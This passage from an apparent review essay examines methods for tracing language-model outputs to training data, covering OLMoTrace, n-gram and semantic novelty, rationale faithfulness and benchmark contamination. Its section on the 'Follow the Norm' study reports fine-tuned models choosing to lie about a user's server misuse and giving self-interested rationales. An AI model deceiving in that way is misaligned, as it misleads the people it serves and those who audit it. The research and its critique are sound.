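At its launch in April 2025, OLMoTrace covered OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and a smaller model called OLMoE. In November 2025, Ai2 extended it to the Olmo 3 family, which has 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Those appear to be the newest models Ai2 has said it covers. Ai2 didn't mention the tool in its announcement of Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 or in its post introducing Olmicro, a set of five small models, in November 2026.

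### What the matches explain

Liu, Blanton and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace to check facts, trace creative expressions and study how models do mathematics. Their example of fact checking is the statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", for which the tool shows ten documents with the same wording. Users can often follow a link to the original web page and decide whether to trust it. However, the tool displays at most ten documents for a span, and ten matches are not ten independent confirmations because web pages often copy from each other.

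The OLMoTrace paper's creative writing example is a Tolkien-style story containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool matches to fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the phrase isn't new, but not that the model learned it from that document. The phrase is short and quite ordinary, and the fan fiction's writer may well have borrowed it too.

The mathematical example is harder to interpret. OLMo had correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. As part of its working, it calculated the number of ways to choose four items out of ten:

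10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

OLMoTrace found the entire expression in the post-training data. Liu comments that the model "could have easily learned it through memorization".

The model could have copied this step from its training data, but a model that can calculate would produce the same match. The formula is standard and has only one correct value, so anyone who writes out the step in the usual notation will write the same string, including a student who has never seen that string.

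The match also covers only a small part of the solution. In the problem, a lottery player picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and the organisers then draw four at random. The player wins a prize if at least two numbers match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that a player who has won a prize has won the grand prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 90 match exactly two numbers, 24 match three and one matches all four, so the probability is 1/(90 + 24 + 1), or 1/115. The difficult part is counting these 115 winning draws. A solver doesn't need the step that OLMoTrace found, because the 210 cancels out.

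A simple follow-up would be to ask the model for similar quantities whose written-out calculations do not appear in the training data. If it did equally well on those, it wouldn't need a memorised string to get 210. It might still have used one in this case, and only retraining the model without the string and testing it again could rule that out.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output", and that they aren't supporting evidence or citations for the answer. Ai2 was less cautious in its publicity for Olmo 3, telling users that tracing lets them see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

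The best case for a causal reading is OLMo 2 13B's false claim that its knowledge ended in August 2023, when its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Using OLMoTrace, Liu and colleagues found post-training examples that contained the August date. The model couldn't have worked out a specific false date for itself, as it could the value of a formula, so copying is a plausible explanation. Ai2 then removed text with such dates from the post-training data of the 32B model. This is close to a retraining test, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether the larger model stopped giving the date. Even if it did, the difference in size might have contributed.

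For other mistakes, OLMoTrace finds no relevant source. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3-Think 32B for a conference biography of himself. The model generated false claims that he had co-founded a company called "co:here" and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace highlighted phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a text about someone else. None of the documents that he saw were relevant. The matches reflected the standard phrasing of biographies and did not explain the false claims.

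### Confident text with no match

A passage without a highlight may still occur in the training data, because OLMoTrace discards most of the short matches it finds. Small edits can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions. Every new name interrupts the verbatim match.

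OLMoTrace outperformed the comparison method on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its matches broke into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace then scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the other method on a measure that gives 100% if the true source always ranks first.

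Some text has no match because the model put it together itself. Researchers often take long stretches of high-probability text as a sign of copying, which suggests that unmatched text should be rare where the model is very confident. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) tested that assumption. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so low perplexity means high confidence.

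The researchers tested Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on the Pile, on four specialised topics. For each topic, they took short quotes from 40 Wikipedia articles and had the model continue each quote five times. They picked out every stretch of at least six tokens in which the model gave each token a probability of at least 90%. They then used infini-gram to search the Pile for every sequence of six consecutive tokens within each stretch.

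| Topic | Windows | Found in the Pile | Repeating part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 988 | 67% | 8% |
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 38% | 32% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 36% | 29% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 25% | 15% |
| All | 4,701 | 41% | 21% |

The search found no match for 59% of the windows. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the higher share for drugs to long, repetitive drug names and to the many biomedical papers in the Pile.

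They give no figure for human writing, but Liu and colleagues found a median match of six tokens in human-written documents, which provides a rough baseline. This means at least half of the six-token windows in those documents occurred in the Pile, so the text Pythia was most confident about matched less often than ordinary human writing. The comparison is loose because those documents covered many subjects, while the four topics here are narrow.

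Two flaws in the method bias the result in opposite directions. The index used a different tokeniser from the model, so the search can miss real matches. The prompts also came from the Pile, so when the model repeated part of a prompt, it was likely to produce a match unrelated to memorisation.

The confidence threshold is also less strict than it seems, because Wuhrmann and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier. With only two candidate tokens, a probability of 90% at this setting corresponds to 82% at a temperature of 1. But the temperature doesn't seem to explain the missing matches. At 0.2, the number of confident windows on genetics rose from 1,337 to 8,787, but the share found in the Pile stayed at about a third.

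A more likely explanation is that the model's confidence depends on all the text before a token, while the search covers only six tokens. If a text introduces a character with an invented name, the model can later give that name a probability close to 1, even though the name appears nowhere in its training data.

Wuhrmann and colleagues sort the windows by their number of matches. They call zero matches "synthetic coherence", one to four "memorization", five to 49 "segmental replication", and 50 or more "frequently encountered text". They acknowledge that the cutoffs are arbitrary. The names also suggest how the model produced the text, which a count can't establish. The model may have written a phrase that occurs twice in the Pile even if it had never seen it there, like the calculation of 210. The counts are still useful in practice, because about a fifth of the windows had between one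 and 49 matches, few enough for a person to read every document.

### Does new wording mean new ideas?

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a lack of matches is a sign of creativity. Twenty-six professional writers read 100 short passages of fiction, half from the New Yorker and half by two OLMo models. They judged whether individual expressions made sense, fitted their context and were original, and an expression that met all three conditions counted as creative. Including a smaller set of passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 judgments.

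Saakyan and colleagues used infini-gram to measure the n-gram novelty of expressions. They estimated each token's probability from counts in the OLMo training data and combined these probabilities into a perplexity score for the expression, which is higher for unusual sequences of words. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of this score was associated with almost double the odds that a writer would find the expression creative.

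Yet the writers did not find the expression creative in 91% of their judgments on the most novel quarter. They called only about 7% of the preselected expressions original, so even a perfect measure would have put many uncreative expressions in the top quarter. The stronger evidence against using n-gram novelty to measure creativity is that about a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average on it. One of them was "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer liked for its blunt insight into a character's mind.

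In the OLMo passages, unusual wording was partly a sign of mistakes. Each standard deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds that an expression fitted its context by about 16% for the older model and 38% for the newer one. The New Yorker passages showed no such effect.

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar limits in the Creativity Index. The index measures the share of words that fall in previously unseen n-grams, averaged over several values of n. Human-written plots scored 0.72 on average, and plots by language models scored 0.53. But unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems scored almost the same (0.76 and 0.75), and accepted and rejected research papers both scored 0.71.

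Even the result for plots is ambiguous, because all the plots labelled "uncreative" came from language models, so the index may have detected who wrote them rather than how creative they were. Lu and colleagues also report that the difference between two cases could change by a factor of two depending on whether the maximum n was 7 or 11.

N-gram novelty fails in another way when a model expresses an old idea in new words, because a paraphrase has few n-grams in common with its source. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compare vectors that represent the meaning of a text. They define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the training corpus C:

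novelty(y) = min over d in C of [ 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) ]

Here φ turns a text into a vector, and the cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. In practice, a search engine retrieves the 100 passages whose vectors are closest to the output's. A slower, more precise model then compares these passages with chunks of the output, each 50 to 500 tokens long, and records the highest similarity for each chunk. Because similarity scores depend on length and subject, Davydov and colleagues divide them by the median score of comparable reference texts, mostly human writing from outside the training data. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as the reference texts are, and a higher result means it is less novel.

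Davydov and colleagues applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When SmolLM continued a human-written document, its text scored about 1. Without a document to continue, both families produced text closer to their training data, though less so in longer chunks. Correct answers to mathematical problems were also relatively close to the training data, presumably because there are few ways to write them. Instruction-tuned models generally gave more novel answers than the original models, even among correct answers.

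Their example for this last finding raises doubts about it. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the original SmolLM2 model answered that it isn't harmful, and the instruction-tuned model answered that it can block the digestive system. The first answer scored 4.88 and the second 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both as correct, but their reference answer is that the gum passes through the digestive system. The second answer is therefore further from both the training data and the reference answer.

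Counting only correct answers also makes the models harder to compare. The smaller original SmolLM2 model solved 40 of the mathematical problems and the larger instruction-tuned one solved 649, so their scores come from different sets of problems. The method is also affected by wording, because shared words strongly affected the embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested.

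## Comparing the vocabulary of fine-tuning data and model rationales

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Such a dataset is small enough for researchers to count every word in it and compare those counts with counts of the same words in the model's outputs. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) did this with text about everyday morality. They wanted an "audit trail" from the reasons a model gives for its actions back to the norms in its training data.

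### The data, the models and the two tests

The data came from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday situations from Reddit and similar sources, each with a moral rule of thumb and a matching action. Nguyen and colleagues took 2,894 records about fairness and cheating. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini expand each situation from about 11 words to a scenario of about 250, and write a norm-breaking rule and action for each scenario. They instructed it to adopt a cynical outlook, in which people expect backlash and act to manage their reputation.

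They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3.2-11B, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B and Mistral's Pixtral-12B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained one copy of each model on the norm-following text and another on the norm-breaking text, and used the original as a baseline.

In one test, every version wrote a rule of thumb and an action for each of 1,819 new scenarios from the same dataset. The lexical measures use these outputs. In the other test, the models chose one of two actions in each of 100 dilemmas and gave a rationale. In one dilemma, an assistant knows that its user, Dave, is mining cryptocurrency on a company server, and has to either reveal this or claim that he is running a simulation. The system prompt (standing instructions to the model) was neutral, favoured honesty, or favoured loyalty and self-preservation.

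Two of the researchers classified a sample of 20 rationales for each combination of version and prompt, without knowing which version had produced them. With the neutral prompt, 85% of the norm-breaking LLaMA's rationales were self-interested, compared with 20% of the baseline's. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its norm-breaking version's rationales still appealed to moral principles. About 65% of the norm-breaking Pixtral's rationales were self-interested, but more than half of its baseline's rationales were confused or contradictory, which makes the change hard to interpret.

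At least for LLaMA, the comparison between versions with and without training on the norm-breaking dataset is good evidence that the dataset changed the model's behaviour. The word counts were supposed to also link particular vocabulary in the data to vocabulary in the outputs.

### Keywords, distinguishing phrases and sentiment

Nguyen and colleagues began with a predefined list of self-interested and prosocial keywords. They calculated how often each one occurred per 1,000 tokens in the training data and in the outputs, then compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

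ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [ n × (n² − 1) ]

Here n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. The result is 1 if the words are in the same order in both texts and −1 if the order is reversed.

They also looked for n-grams that distinguish norm-breaking from norm-following text. They scored the n-grams with TF-IDF, which, like BM25, gives more weight to terms that occur in few documents.

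| Measure | LLaMA | Qwen | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword correlation, norm-breaking data and outputs | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Keyword correlation, norm-following data and outputs | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Jaccard similarity of the top 30 distinguishing n-grams | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Rank correlation of distinguishing n-grams | −0.70 | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| Mean sentiment of norm-breaking outputs | −0.021 | −0.005 | +0.094 |

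If two lists of 30 n-grams share s entries, their Jaccard similarity is s / (60 − s). The values in the table therefore correspond to 14 to 16 shared n-grams, or about half of each list. The paper's main text gives a range of 0.30 to 0.43, and 0.43 would mean 18 shared n-grams.

The sentiment scores come from VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to 1 by its positive and negative words. Nguyen and colleagues describe the LLaMA and Qwen outputs as having shifted to negative sentiment, compared with an average of 0.012 for the norm-breaking rules in the training data. But the differences are tiny on this scale, and they compared *rules* in the training data with *actions* in the outputs. The norm-breaking actions in the training data averaged −0.048, so the LLaMA and Qwen outputs were slightly less negative than those actions.

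### Why one correlation is positive and the other negative

The keyword correlation compares how common different words are within one condition. The n-gram correlation compares how much each term's use *differs* between the two conditions. In the following invented example, the numbers are occurrences per 1,000 tokens:

| Word | Data, norm-following | Data, norm-breaking | Difference | Outputs, norm-following | Outputs, norm-breaking | Difference |
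|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 40 | 42 | +2 | 42 | 40 | −2 |
| friend | 20 | 21 | +1 | 21 | 20 | −1 |
| honest | 10 | 9 | −1 | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| blame | 5 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 5 | +2 |

"People" is the most common word in all four texts and "blame" is the least common, so the correlation between word frequencies in the data and the outputs is 1 in both conditions. But the differences in frequency between conditions rank the words in opposite orders in the data and the outputs, so the correlation between those differences is −1. When some words are much more common than others, word frequencies in the data and outputs can correlate highly even if fine-tuning has moved the frequency of every word in the wrong direction.

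The two results are therefore compatible, but a real reversal would count against the audit trail, because it would mean that terms typical of the norm-breaking data tended to be typical of the norm-following model's outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the top 30 lists, which share half their terms, or with the paper's count of self-interested keywords. The norm-breaking outputs averaged 2.33 such keywords and the norm-following outputs 1.09, a difference in the direction one would expect from the training data.

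One possible explanation is that the script subtracts the norm-following score from the norm-breaking score for the training data but does the opposite for the outputs, which would turn a correlation of +0.7 into −0.7. The code is public, so other researchers can check this. Nguyen and colleagues treat the reversal as real, yet list it with the positive keyword correlations as evidence of a consistent association. If a positive correlation supports the idea that vocabulary passes from the data to the outputs, a negative one should normally count against it.

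### Unrelated texts also have similar word frequencies

The problem with the positive correlations is that almost any two English texts would produce them. Tanaka-Ishii and Terada (2018), in *Word Familiarity and Frequency*, list the ten most common words in three years of the Wall Street Journal and in the British National Corpus, a collection of British speech and writing. The lists share nine words, with forms such as "is" and "was" counted as "be".

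| Word | Rank in the Journal | Rank in the British corpus | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| be | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| of | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| to | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| a | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| in | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| and | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| that | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| have | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The ranks here are among the nine shared words. The squared differences sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (9 × 80), or 0.88. This is slightly higher than the 0.87 for LLaMA and its norm-breaking data, although neither of the two collections compared here is the source of the other.

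Words such as "the" and "of" make this an easy case, but the pattern also holds for much larger vocabularies. Herdağdelen and Marelli (2016), in *Social Media and Language Processing*, compared word frequencies in several collections, using 17,280 words for American English and 20,458 for British English. Spearman's correlation weights every word equally, so the few function words barely affect these results. The correlation was 0.85 between online discussions from 1995 and subtitles from American films and television, and 0.77 between tweets and the British National Corpus. Across all pairs of separate collections, it ranged from about 0.75 to 0.95, which includes the range Nguyen and colleagues found.

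Word frequencies in the training data and outputs probably correlate because some words are more useful than others in almost any text. "Protect" is probably more common than "backlash" in both the norm-breaking data and the outputs, but it is also more common in English generally. The comparison is only approximate. A short keyword list might give a lower correlation than a large vocabulary, but the training data and outputs in *Follow the Norm* were about the same kinds of situation, which should raise the correlation.

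Corpus linguists interpret a correlation by comparing it with others. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) describes work that uses Spearman's ρ to measure variation both within and between registers (kinds of text, such as tweets and web pages). A correlation of 0.87 needs a baseline for comparison, as does a share of matching n-grams.

The norm-following models show that the keyword correlation is weak evidence of where a word came from. Their training data contained only 0.023 self-interested keywords per record, or one in every 43 records, but their outputs averaged 1.09. Prosocial keywords were much more common than self-interested ones in the data (0.20 per record) but less common in the outputs (0.69). Despite this reversal, the keyword correlations were 0.76 to 0.86. The self-interested words must have come mostly from other sources, such as the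 models' earlier training or the scenarios in the test.

### Controls for the effect of fine-tuning

Three further comparisons would help to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the similarity that English texts have anyway.

| Comparison | What it would show | Does the paper have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data with outputs from the model *before* fine-tuning | How high the correlation is without this training | Only for behaviour, not for the correlations |
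| Norm-breaking data with norm-following outputs, and the reverse | Whether outputs match their own training data better than the other set | No |
| Outputs with unseen text on the same topics | How much of the correlation comes from the topic | No |

If the baseline LLaMA's outputs had a correlation of 0.85 with the norm-breaking data, for instance, fine-tuning would have raised the correlation by only 0.02. All three comparisons would take little work, because the necessary texts already exist. The baseline models answered the same 1,819 test items, and GPT-5 mini also wrote norm-breaking rules for those items, which the models did not train on.

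The baseline isn't a perfect control for the norm-following data. Social Chemistry 101 came out in 2020, so the original models may have seen it in pretraining. This is less of a concern for the norm-breaking text, which GPT-5 mini wrote for the study.

The best lexical evidence in the paper is the difference in self-interested keywords between the norm-breaking and norm-following outputs (2.33 versus 1.09), because both sets of outputs respond to the same scenarios. Prosocial keywords were about equally common in the two (0.72 and 0.69), so the norm-breaking outputs didn't simply contain more keywords of every kind. But the norm-breaking rules in the training data all came from GPT-5 mini and averaged 24 words, while the norm-following rules averaged 10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't cleanly separate the effects of style and norms. Training another copy of the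 model on norm-following rules of the same length, also generated by GPT-5 mini, would help separate them.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Llama's base model as a control, comparing it with the instruction-tuned version to find words that became more common after training on human preferences. The list included 28 words that earlier research had identified as overused by language models. In a second experiment, people preferred texts containing many of the listed words, which may explain why this training made them more common.

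Eberstadt (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* that controls can also reverse a conclusion about overlap in grammar. Sixteen models wrote replies in human conversations, and Eberstadt measured how often a reply reused grammatical patterns from the previous turn, such as a noun phrase made up of an article and a noun. The odds of reuse were 56% higher for instruction-tuned models than for their original versions, which looks like stronger imitation.

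Eberstadt then kept each reply the same and replaced the previous turn with one from an unrelated conversation. The tuned models' replies also overlapped more with these unrelated turns than the original models' replies did, and the real turn added less overlap for the tuned models. With the number of distinct patterns in a reply held constant, the tuned models' odds of reuse were 40% lower than the original models'. Much of their apparent imitation arose because their replies contained more grammatical patterns and so had more chances to match. Longer norm-breaking text might inflate overlap in a similar way.

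A low correlation wouldn't rule out an influence either, since training text can pass on a trait without sharing any of its vocabulary.

### The words in a rationale and the reason for a choice

Even if better controls showed that a model had learned to write "protect reputation" from its fine-tuning data, they wouldn't show that concern for reputation explained its choices. Nguyen and colleagues asked for the chosen action before the rationale. Language models generate text in order, so when a model followed this format, its written rationale could not have affected its choice. The choice and the rationale might still have had a common cause inside the model.

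*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *causal* faithfulness if the model's answer depends on the explanation it generated, and *explanatory* faithfulness if the explanation reflects how the model reached the answer. The order of the fields rules out causal faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness.

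Some of the examples suggest caution about using shared vocabulary to explain a model's choice. All three versions of Qwen chose to lie about Dave and gave protecting him as the reason. Fine-tuning on opposite norms changed neither the choice nor most of the vocabulary. Pixtral's norm-following version also chose to lie, but its rationale concluded, "It's better to reveal the truth."

We can't infer from self-interested rationales that they came from the fine-tuning data either. With a system prompt that required loyalty and self-preservation, 85% of the baseline LLaMA's rationales were self-interested, the same share as for the norm-breaking version with a neutral prompt. With a prompt that required honesty, all of the norm-breaking version's sampled rationales appealed to moral principles.

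Nguyen and colleagues accept that rationales may be written after the fact. They argue that accountability concerns the explanation an actor offers to others, so a rationale can be useful evidence even if it doesn't describe the process behind the choice. That is reasonable if an auditor wants to know how a system justifies its choices. But they also suggest that regulators could use rationales to reconstruct a system's logic, which would require the rationales to accurately describe the process behind its choices.

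Other research suggests that models' explanations are informative but unreliable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a model's explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its behaviour, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on six moral dilemmas and found that justifications and choices broadly agreed. But some models appealed to universal principles while choosing actions more typical of someone following rules or social expectations.

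Reasoning may matter more if it comes before the choice. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two models that sometimes acted against their own moral judgment. Asking them to consider what was at stake before acting moved their choices toward that judgment more than a non-moral task of the same length did.

A more direct way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it relies on. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models answer questions by choosing between short profiles, then say what was missing from a profile they had rejected. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a film and said the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

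When three models chose between four options, adding the missing fact to an option made the odds of switching to it 3.6 times as high as adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant for three other models, or when the original three had six options. With six options, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had named than when it was added to one the model hadn't mentioned.

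The same approach would work for the scenario about Dave. The norm-breaking LLaMA's stated reasons for lying were to protect his privacy and spare him possible disciplinary action. A follow-up could state that his manager already knew about the mining and had approved it, while a control version could add an equally long but irrelevant detail about him. If the model answered truthfully more often in the first version than in the control, the risk to Dave probably affected its choice, regardless of how its rationale was worded.

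## Shared wording and benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. If a model's training data contains some of the questions, its score may partly reflect memory instead of skill. Developers call this contamination and usually look for it by searching for wording shared between the training data and the benchmark. Other researchers ask more broadly whether a model scores higher because the vocabulary of its whole training corpus is similar to the test's.

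### Three rules for finding test questions

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-3. The researchers converted text to lower case, removed punctuation and searched the corpus for every 13-word sequence in the test questions. They deleted each match along with a 200-character window around it, but ignored sequences that matched more than ten documents, because most of these were legal boilerplate or common cultural phrases.

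According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each question, and flagged the question if any of them occurred in the training data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta calculated the share of a question's tokens that belong to an 8-gram found in the corpus. It counted a question as contaminated if this share reached a threshold chosen separately for each benchmark.

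The table compares the invented question "Why does a glacier move faster in summer, when meltwater reaches the rock beneath the ice?" with three texts that a corpus might contain, counting each word as one token. The question has 16 words and 73 characters without spaces or punctuation, so it contains four 13-grams and 24 stretches of 50 characters. The paraphrase in the table is "Once water from the surface drains to its bed in warm months, what makes a glacier flow more quickly?"

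| Text in the corpus | GPT-3: 13-grams found | GPT-4: 50-character stretches found | Llama 3: share of words in a matching 8-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 4 of 4 | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Copy with "ground" instead of "rock" | 0 of 4 | 7 of 24 | 75% |
| Paraphrase | 0 of 4 | 0 of 24 | 0% |

The edited copy shares a run of 12 words with the question, one too few for the GPT-3 rule to flag it. The GPT-4 rule flags it if at least one of the three random stretches falls within that run. The probability of this is 1 − (17/24)³, or 64%. The Llama 3 rule flags it if the threshold is 75% or lower.

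All three rules miss the paraphrase because its longest shared sequence is "a glacier". Searching for two-word sequences would find it, but would also flag almost every other document about glaciers.

A match can also be harmless. In DROP, a reading comprehension test, 94% of the questions shared a 13-gram with GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues found that the matching documents contained the passages, which the model is given during the test anyway, but none of the questions or answers.

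### How many duplicates the rules miss

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for differently worded duplicates of questions from two programming benchmarks. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They compared vectors to find similar texts, then had a language model judge whether each one was a *semantic duplicate*, meaning that it stated the same task or a more general one, or supplied the idea needed to solve the benchmark question.

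They found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 76% of the harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. The GPT-3 rule removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones, and the GPT-4 rule removed 6.5% and 0.3%. Together, all the methods they tried removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

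Their definition of a duplicate is broad, however. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but the second problem is probably closer to practice for the first than to a leaked copy of it. Pairs of different problems with the same algorithm made up 63% of a sample of CodeForces duplicates and 43% of a sample of MBPP duplicates.

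A search that also accepts approximate matches can find some of the closer paraphrases. The search tool described in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) flagged 36 benchmark questions that exact search had missed, and a manual check confirmed that several were contaminated.

### How much contamination changes scores

Finding a benchmark question in a model's training data doesn't show that its presence there raised the model's score. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier research in which models memorised test items without using them to answer.

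Brown and colleagues tried to estimate the effect by recalculating GPT-3's scores without the flagged questions. On about two thirds of the tests, this changed the score by 1% or less. When few questions are flagged, removing them can hardly change the score, so comparing flagged and unflagged questions directly is more informative. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 answered 89.9% of the flagged questions correctly and 79.3% of the others. But the flagged questions may have been easier anyway.

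Retraining helps separate the two explanations. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) tested a model that translates Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. The model's BLEU score, which measures n-grams shared with a reference translation, was 77.9 on sentences fully covered by 8-grams from the training data and 39.6 on clean ones. After retraining without the test sentences' source documents, the scores were 73.3 and 40.3, so most of the difference remained. One reason is that half of the contaminated translations also occurred in other documents. Another may be that formulaic phrases, such as those used in offerings, are easier to translate. The result is imprecise because only 16 sentences were fully covered.

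Spiesberger and colleagues added duplicates instead of removing them. They used MuSR, a set of murder mysteries with multiple-choice answers, because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's post-training data. They generated four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions and mixed these 500 texts into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. For comparison, they trained the same models with either four exact copies of each question or no duplicates. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data, on the 125 duplicated questions and on 125 others.

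| Model | Questions | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | duplicated | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | others | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | duplicated | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | others | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | duplicated | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | others | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

With exact copies in their training data, the two Qwen models answered nearly all the copied questions correctly, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates had a smaller effect on the duplicated questions, but they also raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on questions that had not been duplicated. Contamination may raise scores on both flagged and unflagged questions, so comparing the two can underestimate its effect.

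The gain on the other questions could also come from practice with murder mysteries in general. In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts in its corpus that were most similar to MuSR, and accuracy barely changed. They take this as evidence that a similar topic isn't enough. But the corpus contained nothing much like MuSR, so this control can't rule out that any set of new murder mysteries would have helped.

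### Overlap in a language-learning experiment

Overlap between training and test data can also make a model appear to have learned a rule. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) trained a small network on thousands of artificial languages so that it could learn new ones from a few examples. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". On 56 new languages, the network did almost as well as a program that explicitly searches for the rule. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as that program.

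In August 2026, a reanalysis by Tarshish and colleagues, *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, questioned whether the network had learned the rules. They trained it on each language for 55 passes instead of the original 6 to 15, then measured its loss on a million test strings. Loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct next symbol. The final loss tended to be lower for languages in which a larger share of the test strings also occurred in the training set, with a correlation of −0.75 for 10 training strings and −0.65 for 100.

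For example, in the language A2en, every string is a run of the letter "a" whose length is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). This rule is complex by the standards of formal language theory, but the test set has only ten different strings. Almost 96% of the million test samples are "a" or "aa", and both were in the training set. The language aABb has a simpler rule but allows many more strings. Its test set has 13,717 different strings, of which only six were in the ten-string training set. The model's test loss stayed close to its training loss on A2en, but on aABb it rose as training continued.

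The correlation probably overstates the role of memorisation. A language with few valid strings has more overlap, but is also easier to predict. Even a model that had learned both rules perfectly would have a lower loss on A2en than on aABb. Subtracting the perfect model's loss from each result would correct for this. The rising loss on aABb is better evidence, because the difficulty of the language doesn't change during training. However, it shows what happens when training continues longer than McCoy and Griffiths intended.

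Another test avoids both problems by using the original training procedure and a single language, AnBn, in which each string is a number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 "a"s, the model got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. At most 16 of those could have been in the training set, so the model hadn't memorised them all. But it never predicted the end of the string correctly when there were more than 38 "a"s, whereas a model that had learned the rule would do so at any length. The model had generalised beyond its training strings without learning the rule, and a measure limited to common strings couldn't detect that failure.

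### Word counts and accuracy

A model can be more accurate on some questions than on others even when none of them were copied into its training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often the numbers in arithmetic questions occurred in the Pile. Models trained on the Pile were more accurate on questions with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth.

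*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach from single terms to task-grams, which are pairs of n-grams with related meanings, such as a phrase and its translation. One n-gram comes from the question and the other from the answer. The number of times both occurred together in the training data was more closely related to the model's probabilities on factual questions than on translation or reasoning.

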